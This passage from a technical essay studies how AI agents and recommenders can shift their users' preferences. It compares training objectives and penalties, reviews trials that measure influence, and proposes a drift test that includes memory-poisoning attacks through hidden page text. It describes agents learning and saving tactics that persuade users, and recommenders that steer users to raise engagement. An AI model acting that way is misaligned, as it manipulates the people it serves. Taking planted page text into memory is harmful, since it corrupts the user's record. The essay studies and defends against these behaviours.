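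The evidence that selection between versions rewards changing the user is weaker than the evidence for earlier training. The mathematical argument assumes good predictions and a stable environment, and Carroll and colleagues say that real systems don't reliably have either. OpenAI's A/B tests covered usage patterns as well as ratings, so both use and approval had some influence on which version was kept. But GPT-4o received only five major updates in its first year, far fewer rounds of selection than in the simulations, even if OpenAI tested many smaller changes along the way. A two-week test also can't reward influence that takes a year to have its effect. Companies may also select on something other than satisfaction. If Meta does take a cut of Muse's transactions, as Platformer reported, spending would be a natural measure to track.

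The agent's notes can also bring the incentive back. An agent may record what the user wants, such as "needs a firm mattress", or what persuades them to agree, such as "accepts upgrades when reminded of their back pain". If it keeps notes of the second kind, tries variations and saves the ones that work, it is learning from feedback much as a model does in training, except that it changes text instead of weights. This is an inference from how the memory works, not an experimental finding. It suggests an easy precaution: the software could refuse to save notes about what persuades the user, since the agent can find a room with a firm mattress without them.

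## Choosing an objective that does not reward influence

Preventing the agent from saving notes about persuasion removes one way it could influence the user, but the developer still has to decide what to reward when training the model or choosing between versions of it. An obvious alternative to rewarding the user's satisfaction at each moment is to score the agent by the preferences the user had at a different time, such as when they gave the original instructions.

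### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them add up the scores R_θ for the agent's actions and differ mainly in which state of the user's mind, θ, determines those scores.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | θ_t, the user at the time of each action | Changing the user can raise later scores |
| Final reward | θ_H, the user at the end, for every action | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
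| Initial reward | θ_0, the user at the start, for every action | Later changes of mind count for nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have been at each step without the agent | The agent gets no credit for helping the user develop, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | θ_t, but the agent may not alter how the user develops | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
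| Myopic reward | θ_t, counting only the next action | Ignores delayed harm and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | θ*, one version that the developer considers right | The developer has to pick that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | A single objecting version can block an action |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every version of the user to score the agent's policy at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

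Some ordinary training methods resemble these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual chatbot training, in which people compare finished answers, to final reward. The raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

### Alice's three orders

In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the assistant places three orders, and she scores them as follows (the numbers are invented).

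| | Salad | Fast food | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as she started | 5 | −12 | 0 |
| Alice as a fast-food lover | 1 | 20 | 0 |

If the agent serves Alice fast food and soothes her worries about her health, she permanently becomes a fast-food lover from the next order on. Under real-time reward, three salads earn 15, while three fast-food meals earn −12 + 20 + 20 = 28, so the agent does best by converting her. Under final reward, the converted Alice also scores the first meal, at 20 instead of −12, which brings the total to 60.

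Suppose instead that Alice changes her mind before the second order without the agent's help, perhaps because her health has improved. The table shows the best plan under each objective in each case, along with the plan's total. ParetoUD has no single total. The privileged reward results are for a developer who has chosen Alice's initial view.

| Objective | Only the agent can change Alice | Alice changes her own mind |
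|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Fast food three times (28) | Salad, then fast food twice (45) |
| Final | Fast food three times (60) | Fast food three times (60) |
| Initial | Salad three times (15) | Salad three times (15) |
| Natural shifts | Salad three times (15) | Salad, then fast food twice (45) |
| Constrained real-time | Salad three times (15) | Salad, then fast food twice (45) |
| Myopic | Salad three times (15) | Salad, then fast food twice (45) |
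| Privileged | Salad three times (15) | Salad three times (15) |
| ParetoUD | Salad three times | Salad three times |

Under initial reward, the agent keeps refusing Alice after she has changed her mind. The same happens under ParetoUD, because even one fast-food meal and two salads score −2 by her initial view, which is worse than no orders at all. This comparison covers only fixed plans, and an agent that could randomise might sometimes serve fast food and still satisfy ParetoUD on average. Under final reward, the agent serves fast food too early, at the first order, when Alice still wants salad.

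Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward give sensible results in both cases, but these objectives require the no-agent baseline, because Alice ends up wanting fast food either way and only the baseline shows whether the agent caused this.

Myopic reward also does well and needs no baseline, but only because Alice dislikes the first fast-food meal. If she were hungry enough to score it 6, a myopic agent would convert her to fast food at once. A myopic agent also couldn't plan a week of meals.

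Natural shifts reward can also fail, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues this ambition, and if he did become a poet, he would hate it. An agent that judges outcomes by the preferences he would have if left alone will push him into poetry and keep him there. Initial and myopic reward have the same effect.

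Of the eight objectives, only constrained real-time reward handles Derek and both versions of Alice's story without a short horizon or a hand-picked θ. But it requires the user to develop exactly as they would have without the agent. A browser agent that shows someone hotels for two years will almost certainly affect their taste at least slightly, so a strict reading of this requirement would forbid nearly everything the agent does.

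### The harm of holding people to old preferences

Initial reward can make an agent slow to notice change, and it can also reward the agent for preventing change, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They describe a cooking game in which a player at first cares only about delivering dishes, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. Putting a single onion in a pot would make the player enjoy that task a little, which would lower the total reward as judged by their initial preferences. A robot trained on those preferences would therefore block the player's way to the pot.

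An agent scored against the stored entry "prefers cheap hotels" may score highest if the user never stays in a better one. Updating the objective from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because if the agent has kept the user from changing, the user may restate the old preference.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what this costs people when the world around them changes. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. In the simplest version, with one user, the changes at each step are

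change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast the user learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its model of them. M is a running average of the user's past values, and λ is how fast that average updates.

If E moves at a steady speed, the user trails behind it by a distance proportional to

(α + λ)/(λw) = (1/w)·(1 + α/λ)

Without any pull from the assistant, the lag would be proportional to 1/w, and the assistant's pull multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. With the paper's default settings, α = λ = 0.1, the lag doubles. With a stronger pull of α = 0.5, it is six times as long. If the assistant keeps the default pull but updates faster, at λ = 0.5, the lag grows by 20%.

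In simulations of 1,000 users with assistants, the users also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions when the pull was stronger. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

These results follow from the assumptions that assistants pull people towards their past and that there is a best set of values to catch up with. They aren't evidence that real assistants do this, and there may be no correct taste in hotels to lag behind. But the ratio α/λ is still useful because it implies that an out-of-date record does more harm when the agent has more influence. Updating the record faster has a drawback too, since the wedding bookings would then be recorded as a lasting taste. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that rapid adjustment could make a system swing back and forth. They also suggest weakening the pull when the user falls behind, but the assistant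 would have to know E to do that.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. In Alice's case, this favors fast food if her initial view gets less than 19/36 (about 53%) of the weight, and salad if it gets more. An agent that can influence Alice could also shape the future self whose values it is supposed to count.

### Penalising induced shifts

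A more practical design replaces the strict ban on influence with a penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe how a developer could do this before launching a new recommender:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, so that it estimates their preferences and how those change.
2. Use the model to simulate the same users under the new recommender.
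3. Score each item a simulated user picks in three ways: by their preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.
4. Train the recommender on a weighted sum of the three scores.

The objective is the expected value of

r(u_t) + ν₁·r(u_0) + ν₂·r(u_t^random)

where u stands for the user's preferences and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. An item that appeals only to the changed user scores badly on the second and third terms. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender, since they at least aren't chosen to steer anyone.

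The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle. Some regions of the circle made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on these users, with equal weights.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
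| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to one spot on the circle, where they picked items they would initially have valued at about zero. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the recommender was trained on that sum. It also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss the paper calls slight but many companies probably would not.

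A harder test trained the recommenders on the learned model of the users instead of the users themselves, as a real developer would have to. When evaluated on the true simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so most of the penalty's benefit remained. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm, scoring the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than double its true score.

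The simulated users don't show how real people would respond, and the researchers set up the simulation so that manipulation would be worthwhile. The penalty can also discourage harmless changes, since it applies to any shift the developer hasn't listed as safe.

For Alice, equal weights work well if her development without the agent replaces the random recommendations. When only the agent can change her, converting her scores 28 − 36 − 36 = −44, against 45 for three salads. When she changes her own mind, a salad followed by two fast-food meals scores 45 − 19 + 45 = 71, against 29 for three salads. But if her initial view gets more than about 2.2 times the weight of each other term, the agent refuses her again, so the strength of the penalty also affects how easily she can change her mind.

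### Ignoring gains that come from changing the user

Another design leaves the user's preferences free to change but gives the agent no credit for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it's hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They treat a user's preferences as delicate. Their objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

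To calculate this, the developer replaces the user's later preferences with ones that don't depend on the agent's action. There are three ways to choose them:

- simulate how the user would develop under a default policy that the developer trusts
- apply a rule for how such preferences usually develop
- assume that the preferences stay as they are now.

In a simple example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. With a path-specific objective, the agent values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

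An agent with this objective would also treat Alice sensibly. When it considers fast food for the first order, it values the later orders as if she still disliked fast food, so there is no gain from converting her. If she changes her mind unaided, the agent starts from her new preference at the next decision and orders what she wants. (It would not if the developer had fixed her preferences once, at the start, because that amounts to initial reward.)

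The method is limited because an agent can change someone without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. The readers' preferences still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and there was little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

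Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already encounter many influences on them. Tastes in hotels may be less stable, because a user with a single booking agent gets most of their suggestions from one source. The method also lets the agent act on accidental changes in preferences. If a careless remark gave Alice a taste for fast food, the agent would then serve it to her, just as it takes the short way once the person is in the river.

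### An influence budget

A limit on the total amount of change would also cover accidents. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one as part of a theoretical sketch, without experiments. At each step t, let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we expect the user to have with the agent and those we expect under a baseline. The agent may maximise its estimate of the user's well-being, provided that

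Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the influence budget, and δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change.

Suppose we measure taste by the price a user would choose for an ordinary night, which would stay at $90 without the agent. The agent's suggestions raise it by $2 per trip. The gaps from $90 over five trips are $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10, which add up to $30. If B is $30 and δ_max is $10, the agent has used its whole budget. On the sixth trip it would exceed the budget even if it stopped raising the price, because the $10 gap would count again. A small change therefore uses more of the budget the longer it lasts, which seems right if the concern is harm over time. But the developer then has to choose the period together with the budget.

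Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control speed, but it applies to Δ(t), the whole gap from the baseline, so a $10 jump on the first trip would satisfy it just as well as a gradual rise. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap the change in the gap from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so an agent equally likely to push the user up or down by $50 would appear to have no influence.

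In Alice's case, a small budget prevents the agent from converting her but lets her change her own mind, because the baseline changes with her. Unlike constrained real-time reward, a budget also allows the small effects that any useful agent has. The framework adds a test of whether the user would endorse what happened, judged by their preferences at the end. A converted Alice would endorse her conversion, so the test has the same weakness as final reward unless the budget prevents the conversion.

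### When the user wants to change

Some people want an agent to influence them. Carroll and colleagues point out that for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, good influence may be the main reason to have the system. A browser agent might help someone learn to cook or stop gambling online.

A ban or penalty on influence tends to block this kind of help. Diana, for example, is a tired user whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, and her scores are the same as Bob's. With equal weights, the shift penalty scores three nudges at 100 − 300 − 300 = −500 and doing nothing at 90, and a longer horizon widens the gap. A penalty weak enough to allow Diana's trainer would also allow the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD blocks the trainer too, because Diana's tired self scores the nudges below doing nothing.

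With a path-specific objective, the result depends on what the user values now. If someone who gambles asks the agent to block betting sites, it can, because the user already wants them blocked. But the agent isn't rewarded if the user later loses interest in gambling, so it has no reason to find out which reminders work best. The developer could make an exception by leaving the urge to gamble out of the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar with readers' loyalty to the news site, because they thought it was fair to build loyalty through good service.

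An influence budget can allow for teaching if its baseline includes the changes a teacher would cause. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system. An agent that changed a student as much as a tutor would, and in the same way, would then use none of its budget. They also argue that a baseline of no intervention is not enough for problems such as addiction, where leaving people alone preserves the harm. For an adult's own habits, the user's explicit request is probably the best authority on which changes count as improvements, provided the agent didn't talk them into making that request.

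A request of this kind can also conflict with what the user wants later. Alice originally asked the agent to refuse her future requests for fast food. If she now requests it because her health has improved, refusing her is lock-in, but if she has a craving, refusing her is what she asked for. The scores are the same in both cases, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about how one's own preferences should change.

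When Alice makes the request, the agent can ask how long the rule should last and how she may cancel it, and record her answers. For example, she might choose a day's delay before a cancellation takes effect. The delay would usually outlast a craving but not a considered change of mind.

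## Measuring the agent's influence on the user

Penalties and influence budgets need an estimate of how much the agent has changed the user. At time t, this is

influence = θ_t with the agent − θ_t under the no-agent baseline

To subtract the preferences a user would have had without the agent from the ones they have now, we need to express preferences as a number, such as the share of $280 rooms a user would pick from a shuffled list of cheap and expensive ones. Suppose this share rises from 30% to 50% over a user's first year with an agent. If a pay rise would have raised it to 45% without the agent, the agent's influence is 5 percentage points. If the share would have fallen to 20% without the agent, the influence is 30 points.

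Nobody can observe what a user's preferences would have been without the agent, so researchers have to estimate them from other people, from the same person at other times, or from occasions when the agent happened to act differently. They should also measure preferences on lists the agent hasn't sorted, since its sorting can change what the user books without changing their tastes.

### Randomised groups

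The strongest evidence comes from giving the agent to a random half of a large group and withholding it from the rest. Six months later, everyone chooses from the same shuffled lists without an agent's help. Changes in pay, season and fashion affect both halves alike, so the difference between their average choices estimates the agent's average influence. A company could run such a trial at launch by admitting randomly chosen applicants six months before the others.

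Randomisation balances the groups only at the start. If users who resent being shown expensive hotels stop using the agent, and the researchers lose touch with them, the remaining users will seem to like such hotels more than the full group would have. People in the control group may also sign up for another company's agent, or travel with someone who has one. Either kind of exposure would make the agent's influence look smaller than it is.

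The result also depends on what the control group gets. Comparing an agent that remembers its user with one that doesn't can measure the influence of memory, but it misses any influence the two agents share.

### Periods without the agent

A smaller study can compare how each person behaves with and without the agent's suggestions. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) tested a browser extension that learns how one person searches and suggests the next step. Eighteen participants used it for a week with the suggestions off and then for two weeks with them on. Their queries grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms on average, and their sessions shrank from 6.8 to 5.2 queries.

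The assistant may well have caused both changes, but every participant had the two periods in the same order, and there was no control group. An essay deadline in the third week could have had a similar effect.

The extension also became better at predicting its users' actions. After learning from the first 80% of a person's actions, it predicted 38.7% of the rest correctly, compared with 31.2% for the best generic model. But its suggestions were turned on throughout, so some of this gain may have come from people following them and becoming easier to predict.

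Randomising the order of the periods deals with deadlines but not with carry-over, which is influence that persists after the agent is off. Suppose the agent has raised a user's share of expensive rooms from 30% to 50%, and that half of this 20-point influence remains in the first week after it is turned off and a quarter in the second. The user's average over the two weeks is then 37.5%, so the comparison shows an influence of 12.5 points instead of 20. If the change is permanent, the comparison shows none.

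Researchers can leave a gap after each switch and ignore the choices the user makes during it. This helps if the agent's influence fades, but no gap is long enough if the change is permanent. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, turning the algorithm on changed people's views, but turning it off had no comparable effect.

If there is a record of the user's choices from before they had the agent, checking whether their new choices carry over to times when they act without it can help to distinguish an induced preference shift from a change in behaviour alone. But a pay rise could also change the user's choices in a way that looks like a preference shift.

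### Randomised suggestions

An agent can also randomise its suggestions during one person's ordinary use. For each grocery order, it could decide by chance whether to suggest the premium brand or list the brands in random order. Over many orders, the effects of mood and season balance out between the two groups of orders, and the user can keep using the agent throughout.

Comparing the user's choices with and without a suggestion measures only the suggestion's immediate effect. If a year of suggestions has made the user fonder of premium brands, the user will choose those brands more often in both cases, so the long-term change mostly cancels out.

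To detect the long-term change, the agent could randomly choose which types of product to make suggestions for. For several months it might make suggestions for coffee and pasta but not for tea and rice. The researchers would then compare how far the user's tastes had moved in each set. This fails if the influence spreads between sets. For example, someone who comes to prefer premium coffee may start buying premium tea as well.

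### Logged choices

Without an experiment, researchers have to work from logs. If the agent sometimes chose actions at random and logged the probability of each action, they can reweight the choices, as in the earlier example of hotels A and B. This method needs correct probabilities and a lot of data. The 100 visits in that example provide only about as much information on the effect of order as 36 visits split evenly between the two orders.

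If the agent didn't randomize any of its suggestions, the log has to contain everything that affected both the suggestion and the user's choice in order to measure the agent's influence. Suppose an agent reads an email about the user's pay rise and starts suggesting better hotels. If the log omits the email, the agent will appear to have caused bookings that the user would have made anyway.

Sometimes an outside event provides the missing randomness. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used such events to study recommendations on Amazon. Someone looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat that they would have searched for anyway. The paper calls this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which would not have happened without the recommendation.

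Sharma and colleagues searched nine months of browsing data from 2.1 million people for days when visits to one product jumped to at least five times their usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed roughly constant. Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. Interest in the recommended books hadn't risen, so the recommendations caused these extra clicks. At the same rate, recommendations would cause at most 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and at least 9 would have happened anyway.

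The daily figures are invented, but the rates match the study's results. Across more than 4,000 such jumps, the causal click rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. Clicks on recommendations made up about 30% of visits to product pages, so the recommendations caused roughly 8% of those visits. This fits an earlier experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, run on a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users. A random group that saw recommendations for a month viewed 5% to 9% more pages than the others.

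Popular products and e-books were over-represented among the jumps, and Amazon did not tailor these recommendations to the person viewing them, so the share of clicks caused by recommendations could be different for a personal agent. Still, attributing every click to the recommender would have overstated its effect at least fourfold, and a developer who measures an agent's influence by counting accepted suggestions risks the same error.

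The study counts page views, so it doesn't rule out that recommendations change tastes. A shopper who would have searched for the hat anyway may have become interested in hats because of last year's recommendations.

### How many choices a test needs

Suppose a user picks the premium brand 50% of the time without a suggestion, and we want to know whether a suggestion raises this to 70%. By the usual standard, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). The number of choices needed in each condition is

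n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.7 and 0.5, this gives

n = (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.2² ≈ 93

The test therefore needs 186 choices in all. Someone who makes ten comparable choices a week would need about 19 weeks to complete it, during which their tastes may change for other reasons. Smaller effects take far longer to detect.

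| Rates to tell apart | Choices per condition | At ten choices a week | At six hotel bookings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 4 weeks | 7 years |
| 70% and 50% | 93 | 19 weeks | 31 years |
| 60% and 50% | 388 | 78 weeks | 129 years |
| 55% and 50% | 1,565 | 6 years | 522 years |

For hotel choices, a test on a single user can detect only a very large effect. Pooling users makes the test feasible. If 19 users each make ten grocery choices in a week, half with a suggestion and half without, the study has 190 choices. It compares each user's choices with and without suggestions, so it matters little that some users like premium brands more than others.

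Comparing separate groups of users takes more data, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten choices per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 93 choices become about 344, which requires 35 users in each group.

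But pooling data across users estimates an average effect, which doesn't show whether the agent has changed a particular user. An estimate for one person can also use data from the others, much as the estimate for family trips used the user's general habits, but it will mostly reflect the others' behavior until that person has made many choices.

### Trials lasting days or weeks

Several recent trials randomised hundreds or thousands of people to different versions of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers compared three versions: one that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of the user from a survey, and one that had no personal information.

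People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, but these ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. Without the third group, the researchers might have attributed changes that came from repeated use to personalisation. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the rise could also partly reflect people getting used to the task or the daily questionnaire. Measuring that effect would require a group without a chatbot.

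Personalisation did make some difference. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice. But the version with memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions about how to personalise may have been the cause. Over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the memory version, although people using it didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. The researchers treat this second result as exploratory.

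*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 people in the UK talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomized whether the model had access to earlier chats.

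At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers beforehand. Access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes.

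This is good evidence of an induced preference shift, since the researchers assigned the versions at random and asked people what they wanted before and after. However, it shows the effect of a warm AI compared with a cold one, not with no AI. The closest baseline to having no agent was a separate study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and answered again a month later. They were less interested in AI companionship than people who had talked to an AI all month, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. A behavioural measure was less clear. At the end of the month, 44% of participants took extra time to say goodbye to the AI, but on average they did so about as often with the cold versions as with the warm ones.

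The choice of comparison matters even more in Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two of their experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then had a five-minute chat with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had chatted with the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a stranger. It is tempting to conclude that the AI won people over. But about two thirds of participants had picked the AI before the chat, so most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to do so again. (The wording of the two questions differed slightly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

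Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. A browser agent that only books rooms may therefore cause less of this shift than one that also chats about the user's life.

### What satisfaction ratings miss

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether developers could detect influence from users' ratings instead of running such trials. They asked 240 people to rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own, so any general movement towards it was evidence of influence. For half the participants, the AI linked its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job or income, but kept the evidence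 and the recommendation the same.

With these personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. But the researchers detected no difference in seven ratings of the AI, including its quality, trustworthiness and likeability, or in how willing people were to use it again. Someone monitoring only those ratings would have missed the influence.

The effect depended on the measure. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, and these ratings moved towards the AI's recommendation by the same amount with and without the personal arguments. The decisions were hypothetical and followed a single conversation. The experiment also had no group that ranked the stocks twice without an AI, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

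People can rate an AI as more persuasive when it changes their opinions less. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with an AI that took a randomly assigned side. They rated the AI as more competent, trustworthy, satisfying and persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its side when it disagreed.

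Some of that movement may be a statistical artefact. Answers vary a little from one survey to the next, so people who first gave a strong opinion tend to give a milder one the second time. This looks like persuasion if the AI disagreed with them, and like the reverse if it agreed. A control group that answered twice without a discussion would have shown how much of the movement was real. Either way, the ratings of persuasiveness were misleading, since people gave higher ratings to the AI that had changed their opinions less.

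Satisfaction ratings can show whether people find an agent pleasant and useful, and repeated ratings can show whether its appeal lasts, but neither can measure influence. Greater influence came with unchanged ratings in Rahman and colleagues' experiment and with lower ratings in Eder and colleagues' experiment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people wanted more of an AI even as they came to like it less. A developer therefore can't correct the ratings for influence by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

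Asking people directly whether the AI influenced them is also unreliable. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who heard personal arguments reported more influence, 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46. But in Eder and colleagues' experiment, people's impressions of which AI was persuasive were the reverse of what their opinions showed. It is safer to record what people choose before and after, and to assign the recommendation at random so that movement towards it is easier to detect.

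None of these studies tests a browser agent that acts for its user over months. The chatbot trials lasted four weeks at most, and Zerhoudi and Granitzer's extension, which suggested searches, ran for two weeks. The e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is closer to shopping, but it ended once the participant chose a book. A booking agent might have less influence than these chatbots because it spends less time talking to its user, or more because it decides which hotels the user sees. Akbulut and colleagues warn that personalising from richer material, such as browsing history, emails and calendars, may affect people differently from the chat summaries and survey answers they tested.

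## Testing an agent for preference drift

Trials with people take months, and even a good one can't show why a particular user changed. With simulated users, developers decide what each user wants and what causes those wants to change, so they can tell whether the agent drew the right conclusion. The test described here is a proposal. Researchers have published most of its parts, but none of the benchmarks discussed below combines them.

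### Four histories with the same ending

Each set in the test contains four histories of one simulated user. The user books $90 rooms for two years, then three $280 rooms within two months. Those three bookings are identical in all four histories, including the hotel and date, but their cause is different in each.

| Cause | Clues in the history | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | The user mentions a better-paid job, then picks the rooms from full lists for three unrelated trips | Update the general entry and keep the old one with its dates |
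| Passing need | The calendar shows that all three trips are for a sister's wedding | Save at most a note that expires after the wedding |
| Page content | The site preselects the expensive room, and hidden text on a page claims that this guest prefers upmarket hotels | Record nothing about the user's taste |
| Agent influence | The log shows that the agent listed the expensive hotel first and left out cheaper ones | Mark the bookings as following a suggestion, and show cheap rooms again |

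HorizonBench already generates histories by fixing the preferences first and then writing conversations to match. In the agent-influence history, an earlier version of the agent makes the suggestions, so every agent in the test reads the same log.

The clues have to be clear enough for a careful reader. Before using a set, the developer could ask three people to name the cause of each history, and drop the set if most of them get one wrong.

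An agent that looks only at the last three bookings has to treat all four histories alike. Hossain and colleagues prove a related limit for rules that consider only two things: how long the old entry has gone without support, and which channel the new evidence came through. Against an attacker who imitates real changes as closely as possible, any such rule satisfies

rate of accepting planted claims + rate of rejecting real changes ≥ 1 − δ

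δ measures how different the imitation looks from a real change, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If δ is 0.2 and the agent accepts only 10% of planted claims, it will also reject at least 70% of real changes. It can do better only by using the rest of the history.

Some of the page histories should also disguise where the text came from. In one of Hossain and colleagues' attacks, the user pastes a passage from a planted document into the chat, so the passage is labeled as coming from the user. Against a filter that treats everything the user enters as trusted, this attack succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% when the agent read the planted text directly.

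In the agent-influence history, only the user's behaviour has changed. The developer could add a variant in which the suggestions also changed the user's taste. This variant needs a separate score because it is debatable whether the agent should serve a taste it helped to create.

The test must also avoid giving away the answer. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that agents did worse after a user revised a request, but that this gap disappeared when the simulated user restated the complete request at the end. So in the hotel test, the user's next request should be "find me a room in Porto for Saturday", without "somewhere nice".

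### Testing again weeks later

After recording the agent's first response, the developer continues the simulation for another eight weeks, with the agent now acting live. The user asks for a room for an ordinary weekend, then one for a work trip, and so on. This reveals errors that the first check misses, such as when an agent describes the wedding bookings correctly but fails to give the note an end date. It also gives an agent that was too cautious about a lasting change time to adapt.

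Simulations of this length are feasible. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran a 60-day simulation in which users' goals and interests changed along with a shared environment.

The live part needs a user whom the agent can influence. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a simulated user whose beliefs and values change slowly, and only for a good reason, while its emotions and intentions respond to each message. However, a language model decides what counts as a good reason, so the developer wouldn't know how easily the simulated user could be swayed.

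Storing the simulated user's preferences in a short program would be safer. The program picks the hotel using the logit model, and the language model only puts the user's messages into words. The developer can then set exactly how much the agent's suggestions change those preferences. For example, each suggested $280 room the user accepts might raise their chance of choosing such a room next time by one percentage point in one run and have no effect in another.

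The developer also runs each user a second time with the same life events but no agent. This second run provides the no-agent baseline.

### Five measures

- Wrong adoption is the share of histories in which the agent turns a passing need, page content or its own influence into a lasting preference. The developer reports it separately for each cause.
- Delay is the number of bookings between a real change and the first one the agent handles correctly. The ideal is a single mistake, as in PAHF. An agent that never adopts the change has no delay, so the report must count it as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average.
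- Survival is the share of planted entries still in the record after eight weeks, including paraphrases and fragments. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compare snapshots of the memory, which lets them distinguish an original planted entry from copies the agent wrote later.
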